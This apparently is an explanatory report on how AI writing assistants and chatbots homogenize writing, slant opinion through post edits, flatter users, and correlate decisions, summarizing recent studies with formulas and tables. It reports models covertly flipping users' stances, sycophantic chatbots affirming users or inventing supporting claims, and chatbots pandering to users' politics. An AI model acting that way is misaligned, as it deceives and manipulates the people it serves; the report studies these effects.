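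Researchers often compare a single AI text with a single human one, according to *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), but this can't show a loss of variety. A trial can detect such a loss by comparing users with each other, and it need not be large. If scores for writing complexity follow a bell curve, about 560 texts per group give an 80% chance of detecting a 21% fall in variance, and 65 are enough for a 50% fall.

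The trial's result also allows a rough forecast. Suppose two users' texts are more similar than other pairs of texts by an amount s, and a share p of all writers use the assistant. Two writers picked at random are both users with probability p², so average similarity across the population rises by p²·s. The rise at 1% coverage is one ten-thousandth of the rise at full coverage, and at 50% coverage it is a quarter. Monitoring all new writing during a pilot would reveal nothing, but comparing the pilot users' texts with each other would give an estimate of s.

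A pilot can measure how similar AI makes its participants' writing and ideas, but not what would be lost if everyone's became that similar. During the pilot, people outside it still supply unusual arguments and ideas, so nobody has to do without them.

Burtch offers some evidence of the harm that can result when a whole group converges on similar work. During a contest, Kaggle scores programs on one part of the test data, then uses another part to choose the winners. A program that exploits quirks of the first part, a problem known as overfitting, will do worse on the second. Across 129 contests, scores dropped further between the two parts when the programs were more alike. Severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform contests, although a typical uniform contest did no worse than a typical varied one. We would expect this pattern if similarity does little damage until the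 shared approach turns out to be wrong. However, most of the variation in similarity came from differences between the contests' tasks and very little from changes over time, so the result doesn't show that AI caused any of the drops.

The forecast also assumes that s stays constant as coverage grows. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that a feedback loop could amplify convergence, because people absorb the language and reasoning of the AI text they read. Those readers' writing may then become training data for later models. Some researchers fear that such a loop could lock in today's dominant views.

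Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Kosch and colleagues cite a study in which words typical of ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous podcast speech after its release. At ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, AI generated an estimated 21% of the peer reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews put less weight on clarity and significance than human reviews of the same papers. That gives all authors, including those who don't use AI, a reason to change how they write.

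Training may also make chatbots' arguments more alike. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's answers during training. In 66% to 75% of debates, the models gave higher scores to essays with common arguments than to essays with rare ones. Training a chatbot to raise these scores would therefore push it towards common arguments.

Nobody has measured the whole loop, in which people write with models and new models learn from that writing. Wright and colleagues found that newer models make more varied claims. This is evidence against a rapid collapse in variety, since those models probably learned from a web with more AI text in it. But the finding concerns what models write, and the people who rely on them could still become more alike in their writing and ideas. A pilot could not test this, because the loop depends on how widely models are used.

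## A shared slant in AI text and its effect on public opinion

If AI systems make texts more alike, they can also make them lean the same way on political questions. Each change to a text may be too small for the writer to mind, but on a social network millions of people read the changed texts.

### Edits that change a post's stance

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) on 13 contested topics. The researchers told the models either to turn a person's argument into a social media post or to improve a post someone had written on Twitter, keeping the user's voice and meaning in both cases. Five embedding-based classifiers then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

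All nine models shifted texts in a consistent direction on most topics, for example towards feminism and gun control. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so a population that used a mix of them would still get slanted text.

The main analysis left out texts that changed sides, because a user would probably notice and not publish them. Such flips were common, and they mostly went in the direction of the model's slant:

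| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 1.6% | 11% |

The models improved existing posts on the first three topics and drafted posts from arguments on the other two. In one case, the model reversed the stance of a sarcastic post about cracking ice, which had a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model treated the sarcastic alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with a call for climate action.

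Some of the measured slant may come from the classifiers, which labeled about 87% of posts correctly and might mistake a more upbeat tone for support. As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the measured slant moved as expected, though human judges would provide a stronger test.

A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to the slant of its edits. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it. Testing the edits requires no users, so a developer could find this slant before running a pilot.

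### How a slant can grow through a network

It is harder to predict what slanted posts will do to public opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. It works in four steps:

1. Each person i starts with an innate opinion x_i(0) between 0 and 1.
2. People write posts that express their current opinions, and an AI system edits them. A post with opinion x becomes f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. Here ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and 1 − m is the strength of its pull towards ν.
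3. Each person reads their neighbours' edited posts and forms a new opinion. The innate opinion gets a weight of λ, the person's stubbornness, and the posts get the rest: x_i(t+1) = λ·x_i(0) + (1 − λ)·Σ W_ij·f(x_j(t)). W_ij is the influence of neighbour j on person i, and each person's weights add up to 1.
4. People write new posts, and the process repeats until opinions settle.

Suppose that λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, and that the average innate opinion is 0.4. Suppose also that everyone has the same total influence on others. Without AI, the average would stay at 0.4. With AI, editing raises the average post to 0.46, a one-off bias of 0.06. Readers give posts a weight of 70%, so their average opinion rises by 0.042. They then write slightly more favourable posts, which the AI edits again. Each round adds 56% as much as the one before, because m(1 − λ) = 0.56. The total rise is

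0.042 + 0.024 + 0.013 + … = 0.042 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.095

The average settles at about 0.495, so a population that leaned against the proposal is now almost evenly divided. In general, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 1.59 in this example. The network does not always amplify the slant. If people gave their innate opinions a weight of 0.5, the factor would be 0.83 and the final shift would be smaller than the one-off bias.

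The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, replacing the straight-line edit with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. On abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In these simulations, a random 60% of users let the same model edit every post and published every result. The simulations did not include news or other outside events that could affect opinion.

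The figure of 8.9 is the maximum across many combinations of stubbornness and initial opinion. In the straight-line formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so it could reach 8.9 only if people gave at least about 90% weight to what they read. A ratio can also be high because the one-off bias is very small, in which case the shift itself may be modest.

Adoption by 60% of users is high but not absurd. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long posts and 30% of short posts on LinkedIn as fully AI-generated. In July 2026, LinkedIn replaced its tool for enhancing posts with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice. The removed tool was one of the main examples of AI editing that Tsirtsis and colleagues discuss. The switch may not remove the slant entirely, since even grammar-only edits shifted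 the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied.

### What an A/B test would show

In this model, people's opinions depend on the posts they read and not on whether they use AI themselves. Randomly chosen users and non-users read equally slanted posts, so they end up with nearly the same opinions. If a share p of people use the AI, the average pull on posts falls from 1 − m to p(1 − m). The example then gives these results:

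| Coverage | Average user | Average non-user | A/B result | Shift in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0 | +0.001 |
| 10% | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0 | +0.013 |
| 50% | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0 | +0.057 |
| 100% | 0.495 | – | – | +0.095 |

A tiny difference could remain, because a user's edited posts influence friends, whose posts then influence the user. In the job seekers' example, an A/B test at least measured a real benefit to each user, but here it would show no effect on opinion. A larger sample would only make the company more confident that the tool was harmless.

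Measuring posts instead of opinions would reveal the slant, because at low coverage users' posts would be about 0.06 more favourable than non-users' posts. To estimate the slant's effect on opinion, researchers would also need to know how much people influence each other.

An A/B test would work better if the AI changed what its own user reads. On X, formerly Twitter, readers can ask the chatbot Grok to explain a post. If such explanations shifted perceived opinions as the edits in the example do, users in a small test would end up 0.042 more favourable than non-users. The test would therefore capture some of the shift at full coverage, but less than half.

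### Effects on the writer's own opinion

Experiments suggest that writing with AI can change the writer's own views, and an A/B test could also detect that change. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, reports two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total.

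In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all in favour of testing, which they could accept. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, and the effect appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none.

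In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's did not. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

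The way people write with such tools may explain why they don't notice. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions came after a pause of about two seconds, often before writers had worked out their own ideas. Writers then spent their time judging the suggestions and developing the ones they agreed with. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. Writers still felt in full control because they could edit the result.

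A pilot would easily detect a half-point effect. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the effect would be d = 0.4, which takes only 100 people per arm to detect. But the researchers had deliberately made their assistants one-sided, and they measured only short-term effects. If an ordinary assistant had a tenth of the effect, detecting it would take 10,000 people per arm.

Even then, an A/B test would miss most of the total effect if opinions also spread between people. Suppose that using the AI in the example above also adds 0.02 to the writer's own opinion in each round. An A/B test would measure a difference of about 0.02, but at full coverage the average opinion would rise by 0.14, because the network would amplify both the change in writers' opinions and the slant in their posts.

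### How readers see AI-assisted writers

AI assistance can also change what readers believe about the people who use it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in Britain in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. For each of three political proposals, the 1,501 people in the main study rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph, and the writer could edit it freely. Readers rated both paragraphs on 29 attributes without knowing that AI might be involved.

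Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. When their text was AI-assisted, writers seemed to readers 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative on scales from 0 to 100. They also seemed less angry and more optimistic, and the odds that readers placed them in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high. These distortions were about half as large when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

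These results seem to conflict with those of Abdulhai and colleagues, whose heavy AI users were more likely to write neutral essays. The tasks may explain the difference, since Röttger's writers had already given the AI a position to argue for, while Abdulhai's participants could leave an open question to the AI. A slant like the one Tsirtsis and colleagues found moves everyone in one direction, whereas the added extremity here makes supporters and opponents look further apart. A measure of average opinion could miss this, because the two sides' changes might cancel out.

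Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning a new group of writers about this made them no more likely to edit or reject the text. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not clearly help either. The researchers also had the AI write several versions and used reward models to choose the one predicted to distort the stance least. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. The less distorted versions also made writers seem less clear and confident, two qualities people had liked. A company that chose between versions by user preference would therefore tend to keep the distortion.

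In two further experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found their arguments more persuasive. In a game where readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, they gave AI-assisted writers about 1.6 pence more. AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. This advantage was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not significant for the least distorted. Distortion itself may not explain the difference, because the AI changed readers' impressions most when the human writing was weak, so the most distorted paragraphs may have been compared with weaker human ones.

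A pilot that surveyed only users would have found most of them satisfied and missed all of these effects on readers. A small trial can detect the effects if it recruits readers as well as writers, but it cannot show how people would judge each other once most political writing had passed through the same few models.

### Chatbots and political extremes

A chatbot may also influence opinion by discussing politics with its users. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), Burn-Murdoch reports that all the major chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok pulled towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

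The starting opinions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). But James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the starting opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. Rosen-Birch argues that the study Burn-Murdoch cited for these weights does not support them.

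This calculation has the same form as the edit f(x) with m = 0.8, so any user more extreme than the reply becomes more moderate by definition. The analysis is therefore evidence about where chatbots' replies fall on the political spectrum, but assumes that people move towards them. Rosen-Birch also objects that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user more than is warranted, could reinforce existing views. Burn-Murdoch considered this and reports that the moderating pull remained when the chatbots knew a user's politics.

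*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) provides some evidence from real people, in two randomized trials with representative American samples. AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration policy, by 20 percentage points in one trial, and the effect lasted a month. The trials used AI to persuade people, so everyday conversations with AI might have less effect.

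A moderating pull can still be slanted. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, people at 0.1 and 0.9 move to 0.22 and 0.86. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, but their average moves towards 0.7. People who discuss politics with a chatbot and then have it write their posts can also become more moderate while seeming more extreme to each other.

### When convergence is a benefit

Convergence is clearly beneficial when a question has a known answer and the AI gives it, as with whether vaccines cause autism. When the answer is uncertain, convergence can improve individual judgments but make the collective judgment worse. Suppose people's estimates of the chance that a public project will run over budget average 40%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and a chatbot moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards 70%. The average rises to 46% and the standard deviation falls to 20 points.

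If the true chance is 50%, both the typical individual estimate and the average become more accurate. If it is 30%, the error of the average rises from 10 to 16 points, but the typical individual error (the root mean square) falls slightly, from 27 to 26 points, because the chatbot has corrected the most extreme guesses. A pilot that scored each user's accuracy would record an improvement, even though a decision based on the average would be worse. Comparing the average estimate with the truth would reveal the problem even in a small trial.

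Many political disagreements are about values and may have no agreed answer to converge on. Moderation can make compromise easier, but the moderate view is not always better. The campaigns to abolish slavery and to give women the vote began far from the political centre.

Convergence can also be harmful if companies pursue it by making chatbots as persuasive as possible. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the most persuasive AI arguments tend to be the least accurate. People could then come to agree partly because they had all heard the same false claims.

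The effect on public opinion also depends on who controls the direction of the slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's tool for explaining posts and had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. On posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed the post's position and 10% opposed it. On posts opposing abortion rights, most claims backed the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced this imbalance to one line in X's published instructions, which asked Grok to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. When they removed the line, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

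## Flattering AI: from one user to many

A sycophantic AI system pulls each user towards what that user already thinks, whereas a slanted one pulls all its users in the same direction. Experiments have measured how sycophancy affects individuals. Claims about its effects on families, friendships or politics rest mostly on inference from those experiments or on mathematical models.

### What flattery does to one person

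*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, though this figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

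In a live-chat experiment, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic version would therefore have scored better in a pilot that compared the two on user ratings.

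Cheng and colleagues measured what people believed and intended after one conversation with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of what they had done. No group went without AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated themselves about 4.2 for being in the right after disapproval and about 5.2 after flattery. Flattery accounts for all of that difference if people would have rated themselves 4.2 without any advice, but disapproval accounts for most of it if they would have said 5. The study did not include a neutral version of the AI, and Cheng and colleagues note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

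Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, made by removing affirming language from its replies. In their experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not blame the other party more, or consider that party's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that disapproval may account for some of the effect in the live-chat experiment, although the two teams asked different questions.

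Longer use did have an effect. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. Detecting this difference in satisfaction (d = 0.2) takes about 400 people per arm, so an ordinary pilot could catch it if it lasted several weeks and included questions about users' lives away from the product.

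### Why a flattering chatbot can bring choices together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared AI advice with no advice. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

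The ordinary chatbot tended to flatter users in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Conversations with the ordinary chatbot still narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

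A simple formula shows how a reply can favour the user and still have this effect. Let x be the choice a person is leaning towards, measured from the middle of the scale. Suppose the chatbot's reply argues for the choice k + s·x, where k is the same for everyone and s is how closely the reply mirrors the user. If the person gives the reply a weight of w, the final choice is

(1 − w)·x + w·(k + s·x)

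and the gap between any two people is multiplied by 1 − w(1 − s). With w = 0.3, a value of s = 0.3 reproduces the result for the ordinary chatbot and s = 0.9 the result for the more sycophantic one. The gap widens only if s is above 1, meaning that the reply argues for something more extreme than the user had in mind. Praise does not enter the formula at all. This fits the experiment, in which the balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did.

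The two experiments are compatible because they made different comparisons and concerned different kinds of decision. One compared flattery with disapproval, while the other compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. A chatbot can give someone information they lack about forecasting or savings, and on questions with a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made smaller errors after using it. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add little except a judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is at stake.

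They also measured different outcomes. A person can become more certain without moving further from others. For example, participants who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident in their choices even as those choices converged.

### When a chatbot takes both sides of a quarrel

Sycophancy can have a collective effect when both people in a dispute consult a chatbot and each is told they did nothing wrong. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested whether current models would tell both sides this. They paired each of 1,000 disputes from the same Reddit forum with a version told from the other side, and asked four models for a one-word verdict on each version.

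An AI model can tell both sides of a dispute that they did nothing wrong when each gives its own version. In an example from Klem and Peters, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out with her coworkers. DeepSeek's model cleared both sides in 82% of disputes when the researchers used its programming interface (API), but in only 43% when they used the consumer chatbot. ChatGPT's rate was 24 points higher in the consumer version than through the API. Most tests of sycophancy use APIs, so they may misjudge the sycophancy that the public encounters.

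A model can clear both sides of a dispute without flattering them, because sometimes nobody is much to blame. The test did not allow a model to give that answer. Some models may also be less prone to flattery. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short project, found less of it in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

Researchers have thus observed models taking both sides, but Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues followed only one party to each quarrel. An illustration shows what this could miss. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on imagined disputes, participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had received non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Suppose that real users of a flattering chatbot apologise 50% of the time and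 everyone else 75% of the time, that the two parties decide independently, and that a quarrel lasts if neither apologises. The share of quarrels that last is then:

| Coverage | Among users | Among non-users | A/B result | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.3% | – | 6.3% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 6.3% | +6.3 points | 6.4% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 9.4% | +9.4 points | 14.1% |
| 100% | 25% | – | – | 25% |

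The total effect is about 19 points, three times what an A/B test would find at 1% coverage. Non-users are also worse off, because the people they quarrel with apologise less. Unlike in the job seekers' example, the A/B result grows during the rollout, which would give the company some warning.

The 75% figure comes from people who had just read a disapproving reply, so the real effect is probably smaller. The two parties also may not decide independently. One person's refusal to apologise might make the other less willing to apologise or prompt them to give way, and a pilot that treats only one party cannot show which. But researchers could detect the harm without a large trial by recruiting a few hundred couples or pairs of flatmates and assigning both members of each pair to the same version.

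*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports that an AI system that prepares people for mediation affirmed users nearly twice as often as human mediators did (36.6% against 18.9%), and that this went along with more entrenched positions. A second AI checked each message but rejected only 2.6%, because an affirming message can be acceptable on its own even when a long series of them is harmful. Better instructions for the system solved the problem.

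### Ratings that reward flattery

User ratings could spread sycophancy further. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the datasets of these judgments implicitly reward flattering answers. If users rate a flattering answer more highly and the next model learns from those ratings, all its users get more flattery, including people who preferred blunt advice. A pilot would not reveal this, because the model usually stays the same while the pilot runs.

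Some evidence supports each link in this loop, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after complaints about sycophancy. But there is little sign that the loop is still making chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024.

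Demand for flattery may also have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. People seem to like some flattery but not more and more of it, so companies that follow user ratings might keep sycophancy near its current level rather than remove or increase it.

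### How beliefs can spiral

Flattery could also make a user increasingly certain of something false. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite almost 300 documented cases in which people became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations. Such cases don't prove that sycophancy was the cause. The researchers therefore used a mathematical model to ask whether it could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

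1. The user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and initially gives each answer a probability of 50%. She states an opinion, picking each answer as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever claim best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
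4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, on the assumption that the chatbot always reports impartially.

Each claim multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Once the user has heard 12 more claims for the false answer than for the true one, the odds of the false answer are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of it. After a single claim for the false answer, she gives it a 60% probability, so she is more likely to state it in the next round and receive more support for it.

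Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), users almost never became 99% sure of the false answer. This happened significantly more often at π = 0.1, and to half of users at π = 1. With the same chatbot, other users who had started with identical beliefs became equally sure of the truth.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing claims made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose which true facts to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She then used its replies to estimate how often it was flattering her. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values they became rarer, because the flattery was easier to detect.

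The main limitation is that the user gets all her evidence from the chatbot. Real users also read, talk to other people and see the results of their decisions. Real chatbots volunteer counterarguments, as the ordinary one did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

### Splits that an average hides

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) presents a related model in which the chatbot generates examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than picking the most flattering claim. The user takes these examples for independent evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many users then does not change, although individual users become more certain.

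Suppose that 1,000 people each think there is a 70% chance that explanation A is right and a 30% chance that B is. Each tells an AI one of the two, choosing A with 70% probability, and the AI gives an example drawn as if that explanation were true. If A were true, 90% of examples would point to A, and if B were true, only 10% would. On average, 660 people get an example pointing to A and now believe A with 95% probability. The other 340 get one pointing to B, and their belief in A falls to 21%. The average belief in A is still 70%. If the conversations continue, about 700 people become almost certain of A and 300 almost certain of B, regardless of which is true.

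A survey of average opinion would show no change, however many people it included. A small trial could detect the split by measuring how certain each person is, or how widely beliefs vary among users compared with non-users.

Batista and Griffiths tested the individual part of this prediction on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. An AI then gave them further sequences. When these were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% did, and their confidence in their guesses rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a fall of 57 points in the random group. The task was abstract and had little at stake, and participants did not influence each other.

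### Spirals in a network of people

Other people could stop a spiral or reinforce it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, model a population in which everyone talks to both a sycophantic chatbot and their own contacts. Each person i has a belief H_i, which is positive if it leans towards a falsehood and negative if it leans towards the truth. It changes over time according to

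change in H_i = h(H_i) + J·Σ(H_j − H_i) + noise

The function h is the effect of the person's own conversations with the chatbot. It pulls beliefs towards one of two stable points, one on each side. The sum runs over the person's contacts, and J is the strength of the pressure to agree with them.

In simulations with 1,000 people, the population settled on the falsehood and stayed there. Contacts could not correct one another because they had all drifted the same way. A few of the best-connected people were then made "teachers", who moved steadily towards the truth and ignored everyone else. The average barely changed at first, but once the teachers had moved far enough, the population could no longer settle on the falsehood and the rest followed them. Under some conditions, a few teachers who learned quickly worked better than a larger number who learned slowly.

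The model includes no data on real people. Everyone in it uses the chatbot, so it does not show how the risk grows as the share of users rises. It also assumes that everyone holds nearly the same belief, which suits a single rumour that many people find plausible better than it suits sycophancy. A chatbot that validates everyone would push people with different starting views in different directions, and their contacts would then tend to pull them back.

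That correction works only if people still discuss things with each other. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI felt less need to keep discussing the problem than people who had talked to the neutral one. They also expected it to take more effort to make someone close to them understand. If many people had fewer of these conversations, J would in effect fall for everyone, including those who never use AI. This is only a hypothesis so far, as the three-week trial found no change in time spent with others.

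### Pushing apart and pulling together

The same chatbot can push people apart through sycophancy and pull them together by being a common source of advice. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems played users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and the confidence they expressed in the same facts varied with the user. The Financial Times analysis, by contrast, found that chatbots' replies were more moderate than their users.

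These findings are compatible, because any s between 0 and 1 in the formula for choices describes a chatbot that adapts to its user but still argues for something less extreme. Neither set of tests measured how real people responded, so they don't show which effect is stronger in politics. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did measure people's choices, and there the pull towards common advice was stronger. As s approaches 0, that advice becomes the same for everyone, and users who follow it also share its mistakes.

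## Many people acting on the same advice

Correlated decisions are similar choices that different people make because they get advice from the same source. A choice can be sensible on its own but harmful when many people make it at once.

### Why a weak correlation matters in a large population

Suppose that everyone in a market is equally likely to buy or sell on a given day, so that one person's choice has a standard deviation σ of 50 percentage points. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's choices. The sum of n choices then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

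σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The first term shrinks as n grows, because independent choices cancel out. The second term doesn't shrink. With ρ = 0.01, the share of people who sell varies from day to day as follows:

| Number of people | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with ρ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 7.1 points | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 10 |
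| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 5.0 points | 100 |

With a correlation of 0.01, two people would make the same choice only 50.5% of the time, instead of 50%. This correlation would arise if everyone followed the same chatbot's advice in a random 10% of their decisions and decided alone in the rest, since ρ would then be 0.1². Yet if the daily share of sellers among a million people follows a bell curve, it would fall outside 40% to 60% about one day in 20. With independent choices, it would almost never fall outside 49.8% to 50.2%.

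In a pilot with 100 users, the daily share of sellers would vary only 1.4 times as much as it would by chance alone, which analysts could easily overlook. A pilot with 10,000 users would clearly show the correlation between users' decisions if analysts tracked the users' average from day to day. But a standard A/B test averages over the days, so the swings in each direction cancel out. The pilot also wouldn't show how the swings affect the market. If 1% of a million people used the chatbot, the standard deviation of the overall share of sellers would rise only from 0.05 to 0.07 points. It would be 0.5 points at 10% coverage and 5 points at full coverage.

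### Warning drivers about each other

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested correlated decisions among AI agents, which are systems that act on a person's behalf. Fifty agents, each a separate instance of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip on that road takes

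20 + 80n/N minutes

The group's average travel time is 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. Each agent knew these rules, the roads it had taken over the previous five days, and how long each trip took. The researchers varied only the daily traffic broadcast that all the agents received.

| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Average travel time |
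|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The tip and a warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

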